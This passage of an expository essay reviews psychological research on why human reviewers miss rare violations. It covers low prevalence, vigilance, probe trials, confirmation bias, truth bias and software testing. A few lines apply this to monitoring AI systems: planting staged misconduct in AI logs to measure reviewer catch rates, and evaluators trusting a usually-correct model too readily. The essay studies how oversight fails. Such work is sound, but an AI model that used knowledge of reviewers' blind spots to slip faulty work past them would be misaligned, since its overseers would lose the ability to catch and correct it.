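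It is unclear how far this extends beyond simple categories. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners without feedback shifted in neither direction. Caruso and colleagues report similar results for people looking for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, where removing feedback eliminated the bias toward "absent" but did not reliably produce the opposite bias. Their averages, however, imply that people searching without feedback usually still shifted toward "absent", by a *g* of at least about 0.8.

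The effect of a wider definition may depend on the type of violation. A reviewer reading a borderline research proposal only has to decide how to classify it, so a wider definition will catch more such cases. It won't help with a violation the reviewer never notices.

### Long watches

Detection can also get worse as a session goes on. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it tends to appear in vigilance experiments, where people monitor a display for a long time and respond to occasional targets. In early experiments of this type by Colquhoun and Baddeley, people watched a series of circle arrays and responded when one circle was slightly larger than the rest. Becker and colleagues note that participants missed more of the larger circles when these were rare, so rarity and elapsed time can both impair detection in the same task.

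A rising criterion is easy to confuse with falling alertness. Someone who expects frequent targets at the start and gradually learns that there are few will raise their criterion for reporting one. Their catch rate will then fall over the session even if they stay equally alert, and a rest break would not fix that.

How much the decrement affects professionals is uncertain. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may not occur in clinical mammography, where the prospect of finding a cancer keeps readers motivated. A tired moderator reviewing the 400th routine complaint of the day may perform more like the laboratory volunteers.

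### Remedies

A remedy can raise the catch rate by lowering the criterion for reporting a violation, which normally causes more false rejections, or by helping reviewers find and recognize violations, which doesn't necessarily. Researchers have tried forcing people to wait before answering, showing them half the image at a time, and pointing out areas they hadn't yet looked at, all with little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists seven manipulations that Wolfe's team tried. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms.

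A supervisor can mix known targets, called probe trials, into the ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues first asked students to find a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Each student searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when probes were present, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

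In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. Those whose probes all contained the same letter became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Probes raised the overall catch rate from 68% to 76%, but people did not inspect more of the display before giving up. They looked first at objects resembling the target that most of the probes contained. In a fourth experiment, probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they work largely by making a particular target seem common.

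Becker and colleagues believe that probes improve discrimination, because catches rose without an increase in false alarms. The eye movements support this view, but false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. When a target is unmistakable once seen, people can lower their criterion considerably before they make false alarms.

Results are less encouraging for harder images. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared probes, which they call catch trials, with *double reading*, in which two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. To keep the workload equal, they had only one person first examine each image in the probe condition and used the time saved to show known targets. This raised the share of images with targets that each reader saw from 4% to 44%. When the targets were fuzzy disks, meant to resemble tumors, the readers with probes probably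 found more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. The odds that discrimination had improved were slightly worse than even. In an easier experiment with letters, the odds of improvement were about three to one. Both experiments used only seven pairs of initial readers, all without medical training, so they are weak evidence about radiologists.

Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners if they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. They also note that weapons vary far more than letters, so showing screeners every kind often enough may be impractical.

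**False feedback.** Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers and made more false alarms than a control group. Their d′ did not change reliably, so the deception mostly lowered their criterion. They also searched longer before declaring an image clear. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that they were making too many of both errors. False alarms still rose, but misses did not detectably fall. Each group had only 20 people. Employers could hardly keep up such a deception for long, and Lyu and colleagues doubt that feedback would keep working once people knew it was unreliable.

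A truthful message may work better. In another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, people who read an emotive passage about the importance of finding cancers missed fewer of them than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped when people searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms.

**Double reading.** If two reviewers each miss 30% of violations independently, and either can reject an item, together they will miss only 9%. If each falsely rejects 5% of correct items, the pair will falsely reject almost 10%. But real reviewers' misses are not independent, because both face the same difficult items and the same low base rate. Chen and Howe cite an earlier experiment by Wolfe's team in which a target that one searcher missed tended to be missed by the other too. The evidence is mixed, since Becker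 and colleagues cite a later study in which double reading did reduce the effect of low prevalence. A second reviewer who works differently, or who has recently seen more violations, might add more than one who repeats the first reviewer's search.

### From images to text, code and conduct

Almost all these experiments used pictures. The argument about thresholds should apply to other work too, because any reviewer who learns that violations are rare has a reason to demand more evidence before rejecting. But it is harder to predict which way real reviewers will shift. In Levari's study, people judging research proposals, the nearest case to document review, shifted toward rejection.

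Feedback may strongly affect reviewers' decisions. In the experiments, it was usually immediate and covered both kinds of mistake. Office reviewers probably hear mostly about their false rejections. If they learn from the mistakes they hear about, they should lean even further toward approval than people who get complete feedback. This is a guess, because Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of delayed and partial feedback are still unknown.

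A reviewer who skims the last 30 pages of a contract resembles a searcher with a low quitting threshold. But the targets in many of these experiments were easy to recognize once someone looked at them. Kunar and colleagues, for example, chose tumors that untrained people could identify. A programmer can read a faulty line several times and still miss the fault if it appears only when another part of the program passes that line an empty list. Looking longer would help less in such cases, and poor discrimination between faulty and correct code probably accounts for more of the misses.

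Probes are easy to adapt. A manager could plant known bugs in code, false claims in reports, or staged misconduct in the logs of AI systems, where real cases may be very rare. Planted violations would at least measure the catch rate, as Anthropic's swapped command did, but it is less certain that they would improve it. If reviewers respond as the students did to Ts and Os, they will get better at finding only the kinds of violation someone thought to plant.

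## Confirmation bias and belief by default

Besides a general sense of how rare violations are, a reviewer often has expectations about the particular item, perhaps because a trusted colleague wrote it or the first page looked good. When people fail to notice that such an expectation is wrong, psychologists often blame *confirmation bias*. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief, usually unknowingly. That definition covers several habits, which affect a review differently.

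Suppose an editor fact-checking an article expects it to be accurate. She may run only the checks she expects it to pass. She may read a vague source as support. If she likes the article's conclusion, she may scrutinize the evidence against it and accept the evidence for it with little checking. She may also believe a claim because nothing has prompted her to doubt it. An editor can have one of these habits without the others, and some of them can also make her reject a sound article.

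### Wason's three numbers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a simple rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and after each set he told them whether it fit. He told them to use as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

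One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fit the rule, and she announced that it was to add two each time. The answers were consistent with both her guess and the real rule. Her next three announcements were variations on equally spaced numbers, and she found the real rule only on her fifth attempt.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Before announcing a rule, the successful six tried an average of eight sets, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first rule was wrong. The six also tried to disprove their own ideas, proposing an average of 1.8 sets that conflicted with their written reasons for every set that agreed with them, compared with 0.24 for the others. Students often clung to a rule even after hearing that it was wrong. In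 16 of 31 cases, the next set they proposed still fit it.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. But a set of numbers doesn't reveal why someone chose it. Nickerson describes an objection that Wetherick raised in 1962: a student might propose 3-5-7 to support "increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason responded with new analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood the idea of refuting a rule but many did not. His request to use few sets may also have discouraged further testing. And one failure was enough to change some students' approach, since 10 of the 13 who announced a single wrong rule got it right on their next try. (The other three made no second announcement.)

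The students also had to invent the ideas they tested, whereas a reviewer assesses something another person produced. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that students did try to disconfirm hypotheses that they were given and only had to evaluate. Wason's result may therefore exaggerate how reluctant reviewers are to look for counterexamples.

### When a positive test can fail

In this kind of task, a *positive test* means trying a case that should have some property if one's hypothesis is true, and a *negative test* means trying one that shouldn't. Wason's students relied mostly on positive tests, as do people in many similar experiments. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) worked out when this strategy fails.

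Two overlapping circles can represent the cases that have a property according to a hypothesis and the cases that really have it. Any case that lies in only one circle refutes the hypothesis. A positive test samples from inside the hypothesized circle, so it can find only cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes, while a negative test samples from outside it and can find only cases that the hypothesis wrongly leaves out.

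The table applies this to the guess "increasing by two" under three different true rules.

| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None exists | 2-4-7 fits |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1-3-5 does not fit | 4-6-2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1-3-5 does not fit | None exists |

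Wason had deliberately chosen a rule much broader than most people's guesses, so his students could have kept running positive tests without ever finding a counterexample. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", positive tests would have exposed the mistake quickly, and someone who used only negative tests would have stayed wrong. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing a case one expects not to fit the rule from testing a case likely to prove one wrong. The two are the same in Wason's task but often differ in other tasks.

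When a property is rare, positive tests, which check cases that a rule picks out, are often more likely than negative tests to show that the rule is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain a violation, and a reviewer's rule of thumb flags 50 documents, 30 of them correctly. The rule wrongly flags 20 documents and misses 20 violations. A reviewer who inspects a flagged document has a 40% chance (20/50) of finding a mistake in the rule, compared with about 2% (20/950) for an unflagged document.

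The same reasoning works whenever the two circles are equally large, because the hypothesis then wrongly includes exactly as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If *p* is the share of all cases with the property,

chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p) / p

In the example, *p* is 0.05 and the ratio is 19. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate rare things, such as diseases, so a habit of positive testing often works well for them even if they don't know why.

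Rechecking the 50 suspicious documents is less useful to reviewers who care mainly about missed violations, because any mistakes they find there will be false accusations. The 20 overlooked violations are among the other 950 documents. Klayman and Ha recommend choosing tests according to which error matters more. Their example is a serious infectious disease, for which it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

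Another method they analyze is to start from cases known to have the property. In this example, checking whether the rule would have flagged a known violation reveals a gap 40% of the time, compared with 2% for checking a random document from the other 950. An archive of past violations is therefore a good place to look for kinds of violations the rule misses, although it won't include kinds that nobody has caught.

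A reviewer's hypothesis is often that the work is sound. "Every claim in this article is true" covers all the claims, so it can't be too narrow, and any claim the editor looks up could refute it. Positive testing is therefore harmless in itself. But she will learn little if she looks up only claims that would be true even in a bad article. The student programmers made a similar mistake when they tested AI-written code only on simple inputs.

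Reviewers might catch more violations if they tried to confirm that a particular kind of fault is present, though the evidence comes from an experiment that involved no reviewing. Klayman and Ha describe how Ryan Tweney and colleagues repeated Wason's task but called the increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of telling people whether a set fit the rule. People used even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem much more often, because they treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests of that too.

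### Evidence that fits either way

A check can also produce a result that fits both sound and faulty work. Nickerson calls an observation *diagnostic* if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals, but many people consider only how well it fits the hypothesis they have in mind. In experiments by Mark Snyder and colleagues, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to ask questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question similarly, so the interviewers easily found support for whatever hypothesis they were testing.

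Evidence can make people more confident in a belief even when it does not bear on whether the belief is true. Nickerson cites studies in which people guessed the mix of colored beads in a bag and became surer of their guess after drawing a bead that was equally likely whether or not they were right. A long run of easy checks could have the same effect in a review. Suppose 10% of reports contain a fabrication, those reports pass each check 95% of the time, sound reports always pass, and the checks are independent. Five passes in a row then reduce the chance of a fabrication only from 10% to about 8%, but a reviewer who sees them may think the chance has fallen much further.

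Expectations also affect how people read ambiguous evidence. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test, after leading one group to believe that she came from a well-off family and the other that she came from a poor one. The first group rated her above her grade level and the second below it.

If an author's good reputation makes both their sound and faulty work look a little less suspicious, it affects a reviewer's verdicts in the same way as raising the criterion for flagging a fault. A bad reputation has the opposite effect. Hiding the author's name would remove this influence, but it would also withhold useful information if some authors are more reliable than others.

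### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also search longer when they dislike what they have found. Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one of their experiments, in which people put saliva on a test strip that would supposedly reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People who believed a color change would mean they were healthy waited longer for it than people who believed it would mean they were ill.

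In another experiment, people evaluated a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him, according to Decision Science News, looked at only a few before giving up. A reviewer who dislikes an author or a conclusion could likewise reject the work at the first flaw without checking whether it matters. Motivation would then cause false rejections, whereas people who worry about confirmation bias in review usually have false acceptances in mind.

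A reviewer who wants to approve has a reason to stop as soon as the work looks acceptable, and to keep looking if it doesn't. Similarly, Edwards and Smith (1996) describe how people tend to take arguments that agree with their beliefs at face value and scrutinize those that don't. Unequal scrutiny can be reasonable, because a claim that contradicts a large body of evidence is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it. It becomes a bias when how hard someone looks depends on what they hope is true.

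*The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argues that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification. A reviewer who hopes to approve a program can excuse an odd design choice more easily than a crash.

### Lies and truths

Research on lie detection provides the largest body of evidence on how readily people believe what they hear. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. On average, they correctly judged about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Psychologists call this tendency to believe too many statements the *truth bias*.

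People can hardly tell lies from truths. They judge 54% of statements correctly overall, barely better than a coin toss, and Bond and DePaulo put the average d′ at 0.24, which is very low. With that d′ and no bias toward either answer, people would judge about 55% of lies and 55% of truths correctly. Removing the truth bias would therefore raise the share of lies caught by only about eight percentage points, from 47%, and people would still miss about 45%. So the gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies is not clear evidence that people are worse at catching violations than at approving correct work.

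The lean toward belief also varied a good deal between studies. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they tended to believe fewer of the truths, with a correlation of −0.53. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mainly in people's thresholds for calling a statement a lie, and much less in their ability to tell lies from truths.

If the two average rates stay fixed and *p* is the share of statements that are honest, then

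accuracy = p × 0.61 + (1 − p) × 0.47

| Honest statements | Accuracy of the average judge | Accuracy of believing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |

The judge's accuracy rises as honesty becomes more common, even though the judge's skill stays the same. But once more than about 55% of statements are honest, believing every statement would be more accurate than relying on the judge.

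The formula is only a rough guide to what people would do at other base rates. Exactly half the statements were lies for 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, and people may change their threshold when lies become rarer or more common. The searchers changed theirs as tools in luggage became rare, and they missed more tools as a result.

Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. If so, reviewers may find it easier to report a bug, which can be an innocent mistake, than to report fraud. Judges also believed more statements when they had already seen or heard the speaker (62%, compared with 55% when they hadn't, after adjustment for other differences between the studies).

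Reviewers can often check the content, for example by looking up a fact or running code, while these judges had little to go on but a stranger's words and manner. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, cites research in which people detected lies about a crime better when they knew some facts about it, such as where it happened. The d′ of 0.24 is therefore a poor estimate of what reviewers can achieve when they check the content, though it may be closer for a reviewer who judges only whether an explanation sounds convincing.

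### A default or a good guess?

Psychologists disagree about where the truth bias comes from. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, thinks people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. According to his truth-default theory, which he summarizes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people don't normally even consider that they might be hearing a lie. He considers this default useful, since communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time, but it also makes people easy to deceive.

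The theory draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterward, with extra effort. Levine's version centers on a lack of suspicion. People in this default state are right about honest statements and wrong about lies, so their accuracy depends entirely on which they hear.

Asking people whether a statement is a lie prompts them to think about lying. The people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis were all asked this question, so their 47% catch rate may be much higher than the rate in ordinary conversation. Levine says that people often remain truth-biased even after they leave the default state. In his first experiment on the subject, which he published with Steven McCornack in 1990, participants still leaned toward belief after the researchers had made them highly suspicious.

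Street argues that people have no fixed default and instead judge a statement by the evidence about it when that evidence is good, and by what they know about the situation when it is weak. Because most people tell the truth in daily life, this knowledge usually leads people to believe. When they expect lies, it should lead them to disbelieve, and he cites research showing that police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to disbelieve them. He also cites evidence that people can disbelieve as quickly and easily as they believe, which is hard to explain if belief always comes first.

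Signal detection theory supports part of this argument, because a judge who discriminates poorly should favor the more likely answer more strongly. If 90% of statements are honest and both errors are equally bad, a judge with a d′ of 0.24 should set the threshold about nine standard deviations above the midpoint, which in practice means believing everyone.

*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory with 80 people, who judged whether players of an invented trivia game were telling the truth when they denied cheating. Participants learned how often players who showed a certain behavior, such as speaking in a higher pitch, told the truth. Some participants were then told that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the rest were told that it was so hard that most players must have cheated. When a behavior revealed nothing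 about honesty, participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of the denials to be true, compared with 41% for those who thought it was hard. This difference shrank as the behavior became more informative.

The experiment shows that expectations can turn a truth bias into a lie bias. It is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody has raised the subject of lying, because participants' only task was to judge honesty, and they saw a description of a behavior instead of hearing a person speak. People may believe by default until something makes them think about deception, and then judge honesty using the base rate of lying.

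Levine's theory is also hard to refute. Street complains that its list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads someone to suspect a lie can count as one. For example, *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports that most people who read three statements about sexual harassment believed all of them. Learning that the speaker might have a motive to lie made people less willing to believe a statement, unless it was of high quality. The researchers consider this consistent with truth-default theory, since the motive could have triggered suspicion. But the result fits Street's theory equally well, because a motive is information about the situation, and people gave it less weight when the statement itself was good evidence.

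Whichever theory is right, making people generally more suspicious seems an unreliable way to improve their judgment. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes earlier research in which more trusting people had a stronger truth bias but were no less accurate. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* suggests that distrust may make judgment worse, because distrustful people think harder and rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds this implausible because most of the cues people wrongly associate with lying are useless rather than misleading. He expects careful thought to help when the content of a message can reveal whether it is true.

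### Which habits let violations through

Positive testing causes reviewers to miss violations when they have too narrow an idea of what a violation looks like, or when they choose checks that faulty work would pass as easily as sound work. They need better checks to fix this, whether or not they are biased toward the author or the conclusion.

Charitable readings and motivated scrutiny can cause errors in either direction. They are likely to produce false acceptances when the reviewer expects good work or would find it awkward to reject, and false rejections when the reviewer distrusts the author or dislikes the conclusion. Their effect is likely to be larger when the reviewer must judge whether an argument is misleading than when the reviewer is checking a calculation that anyone can repeat.

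Belief by default is the only one of the four habits that always favors approval. In a review, it should matter most for violations that look ordinary and are in a part of the work the reviewer had no particular reason to question. A reviewer looking for violations ought to be suspicious from the start, but after hundreds of sound items may read the next one about as trustingly as a message from a friend.

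If Street is right, reviewers should lean toward approval most when they have little evidence and believe violations are rare, as evaluators might when told that an AI model is usually right. An experimenter could test this by planting the same violations in two batches of work and telling one group of reviewers that half the items are faulty and the other that almost none are. Street's theory implies that the two groups would treat obscure violations very differently and obvious ones much the same. The experiment would be a weaker test of Levine's theory, because a warning that half the work is faulty could itself be a trigger.

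## Software testing and code inspection

Programmers check software by running it on chosen inputs (testing) and reading its code (inspection). In testing, one wrong output proves that a program has a fault, but a thousand right outputs don't prove that it has none, because the next input could still produce a wrong one.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but testing all 2^54 possible pairs (about 18 quadrillion) would have taken more than 10,000 years.

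Larger programs are less likely to be entirely correct. Dijkstra estimated that a program with N parts, each correct with probability p, has about a p^N chance of being correct as a whole. With 1,000 parts that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that chance is about 37%.

The remark has exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a programmer can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite, though in practice it also has to be small. And a failed test proves a fault only if the answer the tester expected was right.

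### Ages 18 to 65

Suppose the specification for an online form, which describes what the program should do, contains one rule: accept applicants aged 18 to 65. Three programmers each make one mistake. The first writes "over 18" instead of "18 or over", the second forgets the upper limit, and the third doesn't consider that someone might type a word, so the program crashes when someone does.

| Input | Right response | "Over 18" | No upper limit | Crashes on words |
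|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accept | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 52 | Accept | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 18 | Accept | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 70 | Reject | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| "forty" | Ask for a number | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

A tester who tries only typical applicants will approve all three programs. Trying more typical applicants won't help, since every program handles all 47 ages from 19 to 65 correctly.

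Picking inputs at random helps with some faults. If a fault affects a share *s* of the possible inputs, then

chance that *n* random tests expose it = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If test ages are drawn at random from 0 to 120, the program with no upper limit fails on 55 of the 121 possible ages, so ten tests have a 99.8% chance of exposing the error. The "over 18" program fails on only one age, so ten tests have an 8% chance. The tester would need about 360 random tests to reach 95%, or one test if they think to check the boundary.

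Even a test with invalid input can be too easy to pass. Gidney (2014) describes network software that should have checked a 20-byte authentication code on each message but checked only the first two bytes. A bad message had roughly a one in 100,000 chance of getting through, instead of one in 10^48. The programmers had a test that would catch a program that accepted everything, but the faulty program passed it, presumably because a wrong code nearly always differs from the right one in its first two bytes. Testing a code with only its last byte wrong would have exposed the fault. Gidney advises imagining programs that are wrong but close to right, and writing tests that reject them.

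### What testers choose to test

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Barbee Teasley, Laura Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software against its specification. Participants tended to test only the behavior the specification described. *Positive Test Bias in Software Testing Among Professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reviews the group's early work. Leventhal and colleagues found that testers ran about four tests designed to show that a program worked for every test that challenged it. Wason's students showed the same habit of positive testing when they were trying to work out number rules.

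Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. The imbalance appeared in every condition, though greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced it somewhat, and errors in the program sometimes made it worse. In a second study, people thought aloud while testing, and most of their ideas came from the specification. The "advanced" testers in these experiments were senior and graduate students, so the results are weaker evidence about professionals than the title of the 1993 review suggests.

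A ratio of four to one is hard to judge by itself because nobody knows the ideal ratio, and a program with dozens of specified functions needs dozens of tests just to check that each one works. Researchers also disagree about which tests count as negative. Leventhal's group counted those that used invalid input, while others count those that try something the specification doesn't cover.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation Bias and Time Pressure*, call a test *consistent* if it checks behavior described in the specification and *inconsistent* if it checks something the specification leaves out. Suppose the specification for the online form also required the program to reject anyone over 65. Entering 70 would be a negative test by the Leventhal group's definition, because 70 is invalid, but a consistent test by the definition Salman's team uses, because the tester is only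 confirming a written rule. Entering "forty" would be inconsistent, because the specification doesn't cover words. This classification therefore measures whether testers think beyond what they have been told. It also implies that confirming is harmless when a specification is complete, but few real specifications are complete.

Salman's team first used these terms in an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland. Master's students designed tests on paper for MusicFone, an application that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. One group had 30 minutes and repeated reminders of the time, and the other had an hour and no reminders. The researchers could use the tests of 42 students, 21 in each group. They compared these with a list of 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones, and gave each student a score:

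bias = (consistent tests written / 18) − (inconsistent tests written / 50)

All 42 students scored above zero, but the score makes some balanced testers look biased. A student who wrote five tests of each kind would score 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18, and scoring zero would require almost three inconsistent tests for every consistent one. The denominator of 50 is also somewhat arbitrary, because the team raised it from 37 after seeing ideas in the students' own work. The simple counts are better evidence. Students wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, and the difference was statistically large in both groups.

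Time pressure did not detectably increase the bias. The hurried students reported more time pressure, with a median rating of 83 out of 100 compared with 55 in the other group, but their average bias score was slightly lower. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

*A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that an older version of ChatGPT, like human testers, showed confirmation bias in the tests it designed.

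### Do unusual tests find more faults?

Neglecting unspecified behavior matters only if it contains faults. In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark asked 14 master's students to write a program that scores bowling games, along with tests for it. Half used test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks. The researchers then ran every student's tests on the other students' programs. They called a test positive if it checked specified behavior and negative if it checked unspecified behavior.

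Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark, in *TDDHQ*, repeated the exercise with 22 students, all of whom used test-driven development.

| Students | Kind of test | Tests written | Failures found | Failures per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Positive | 146 | 226 | 1.5 |
| 14 | Negative | 71 | 348 | 4.9 |
| 22 | Positive | 240 | 355 | 1.5 |
| 22 | Negative | 211 | 1,268 | 6.0 |

In both experiments, the average negative test found at least three times as many failures as the average positive one. *TDDHQ* also describes an industrial experiment in which professional developers showed a similar pattern. Negative tests made up 29% of their tests and found 71% of the defects. Both the shortage of negative tests and their greater yield were statistically significant in this experiment.

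These figures probably overstate the advantage. The researchers counted each failed test separately, so one missing check that caused ten tests to fail counted as ten failures. Some of the failures may also be closer to false rejections than to faults. Where the specification doesn't cover an input, one programmer might return an error and another a score of zero. A test written by the first programmer would then fail the second one's program, although neither programmer broke a stated rule.

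Faulty tests can cause false rejections too. In the experiment with 14 students, 7 of the 224 tests (about 3%) listed the wrong expected answer. The researchers left these out of their counts.

The students could test their programs as much as they thought necessary before finishing, yet each of the 14 programs failed at least three times when the researchers ran everyone's tests.

The researchers also used a tool that made small changes to each student's program, one at a time, and reran that student's tests to see whether any failed. This technique, called *mutation testing*, automates Gidney's advice to imagine programs that are almost right. On average, the tests ran about 96% of the statements in the students' code but caught only about 82% of the changes. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, as "30" does with the "over 18" program. Some changes may also not have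 affected what the program did, in which case no test could have caught them.

### Getting testers to look elsewhere

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) found 65 articles on such biases from 1990 to 2016. Confirmation bias was among the most studied, with 23 articles, but few articles offered remedies. Research from other fields suggests that warning people about a bias, describing it or giving them feedback on it rarely works. Extended training might work, but it is expensive. Another option is to change the task so that the bias does less harm.

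The Oulu experiment fits this pattern. The students wrote few inconsistent tests, even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think of such tests.

In *TDDHQ*, half of the 22 students had to use a technique called *equivalence partitioning*, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests each group. For the online form, the groups might be ages under 18, ages 18 to 65, ages over 65, and anything that isn't a number. These students wrote slightly fewer tests than the rest (219 against 232) but found more failures (878 against 745). The difference in test quality was not statistically significant, so the technique may not have caused it.

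Testing one value from each group of inputs would not catch every fault. A tester who represents the ages 18 to 65 with a 30-year-old will miss the mistake of writing "over 18", which excludes 18-year-olds, so testers often check the edges of each group too. In this experiment, even the students without the technique wrote nearly as many negative tests as positive ones, 108 against 124. All the students were taking a course on checking software, but earlier students on the same course had written twice as many positive tests as negative ones. The imbalance evidently varies a good deal between groups of students.

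### Do biased developers write worse code?

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, looked for a link between how developers reason and how many defects their code contains. They gave employees of a large European telecommunications company Wason's number task and questions based on his card task. In the card task, people see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Many people choose D and 3, but the right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule.

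The researchers then followed one software project through ten releases in 2009. They calculated the share of defective files for each group of developers who had worked on the same files. A statistical model based on the developers' test results accounted for about 42% of the variation in that share.

The link may be weaker than it sounds because the 124 groups in the analysis were different combinations of just 17 developers. One developer with low scores and difficult files could affect dozens of groups. The model also combined many measures of reasoning, which makes it easier to fit so few people by chance. A test on new developers would be much more convincing.

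Among the company's testers, those who reported fewer bugs than average had the better strategy in the number task. That group also included everyone Calikli and Bener classified as trying to disprove the card rules. The researchers had expected less biased testers to report more bugs. Testers who reported more bugs also let more defects through to customers, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

One explanation the researchers offer is that some testers had worse code to check. Suppose one tester receives code with 100 bugs and catches 60, while another receives code with 20 bugs and catches 16. The first reports nearly four times as many bugs but catches a smaller share, 60% against 80%, and misses ten times as many. A count of reported bugs, like an approval rate, therefore depends on how many bugs the code contains as well as on how well the tester finds them.

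Experience didn't seem to reduce bias in these studies. Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, tested 88 people and found that those skilled in logical reasoning showed less bias, regardless of experience or company size. This isn't surprising, because the puzzles require logical reasoning. The result doesn't contradict what Leventhal's group found, that expertise helps a little, because their participants tested actual programs. Someone can learn from experience to check an empty input field without getting better at card puzzles.

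### Reading the code

Dijkstra thought programmers should argue that a program is correct from its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. Such an argument can cover every input, whereas a test covers only one. For example, if the specification includes 18-year-olds, anyone who compares it with the code "age > 18" can spot the mistake without testing 18.

Reading code helps less when the fault is something missing. In the program with no upper limit, every line is correct, so the reader has to notice the omission by comparing the code with the specification. In the program that crashes on words, comparing the two doesn't help, because the specification doesn't mention words. An inspector has to think of that unusual case, just as a tester would.

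An experimenter can plant faults in a program to measure how well inspectors do. Suppose a program has 400 lines, 20 of them faulty, and an inspector finds 12 of the faults but also flags 48 sound lines. The catch rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is about 13%, so d′ is about 1.4.

These values depend on treating each line as a separate item. If the experimenter counted functions instead, there would be fewer sound items, and the same false alarms could produce a much higher false rejection rate. Comparing d′ between inspection experiments is therefore risky unless the experiments divide the code the same way.

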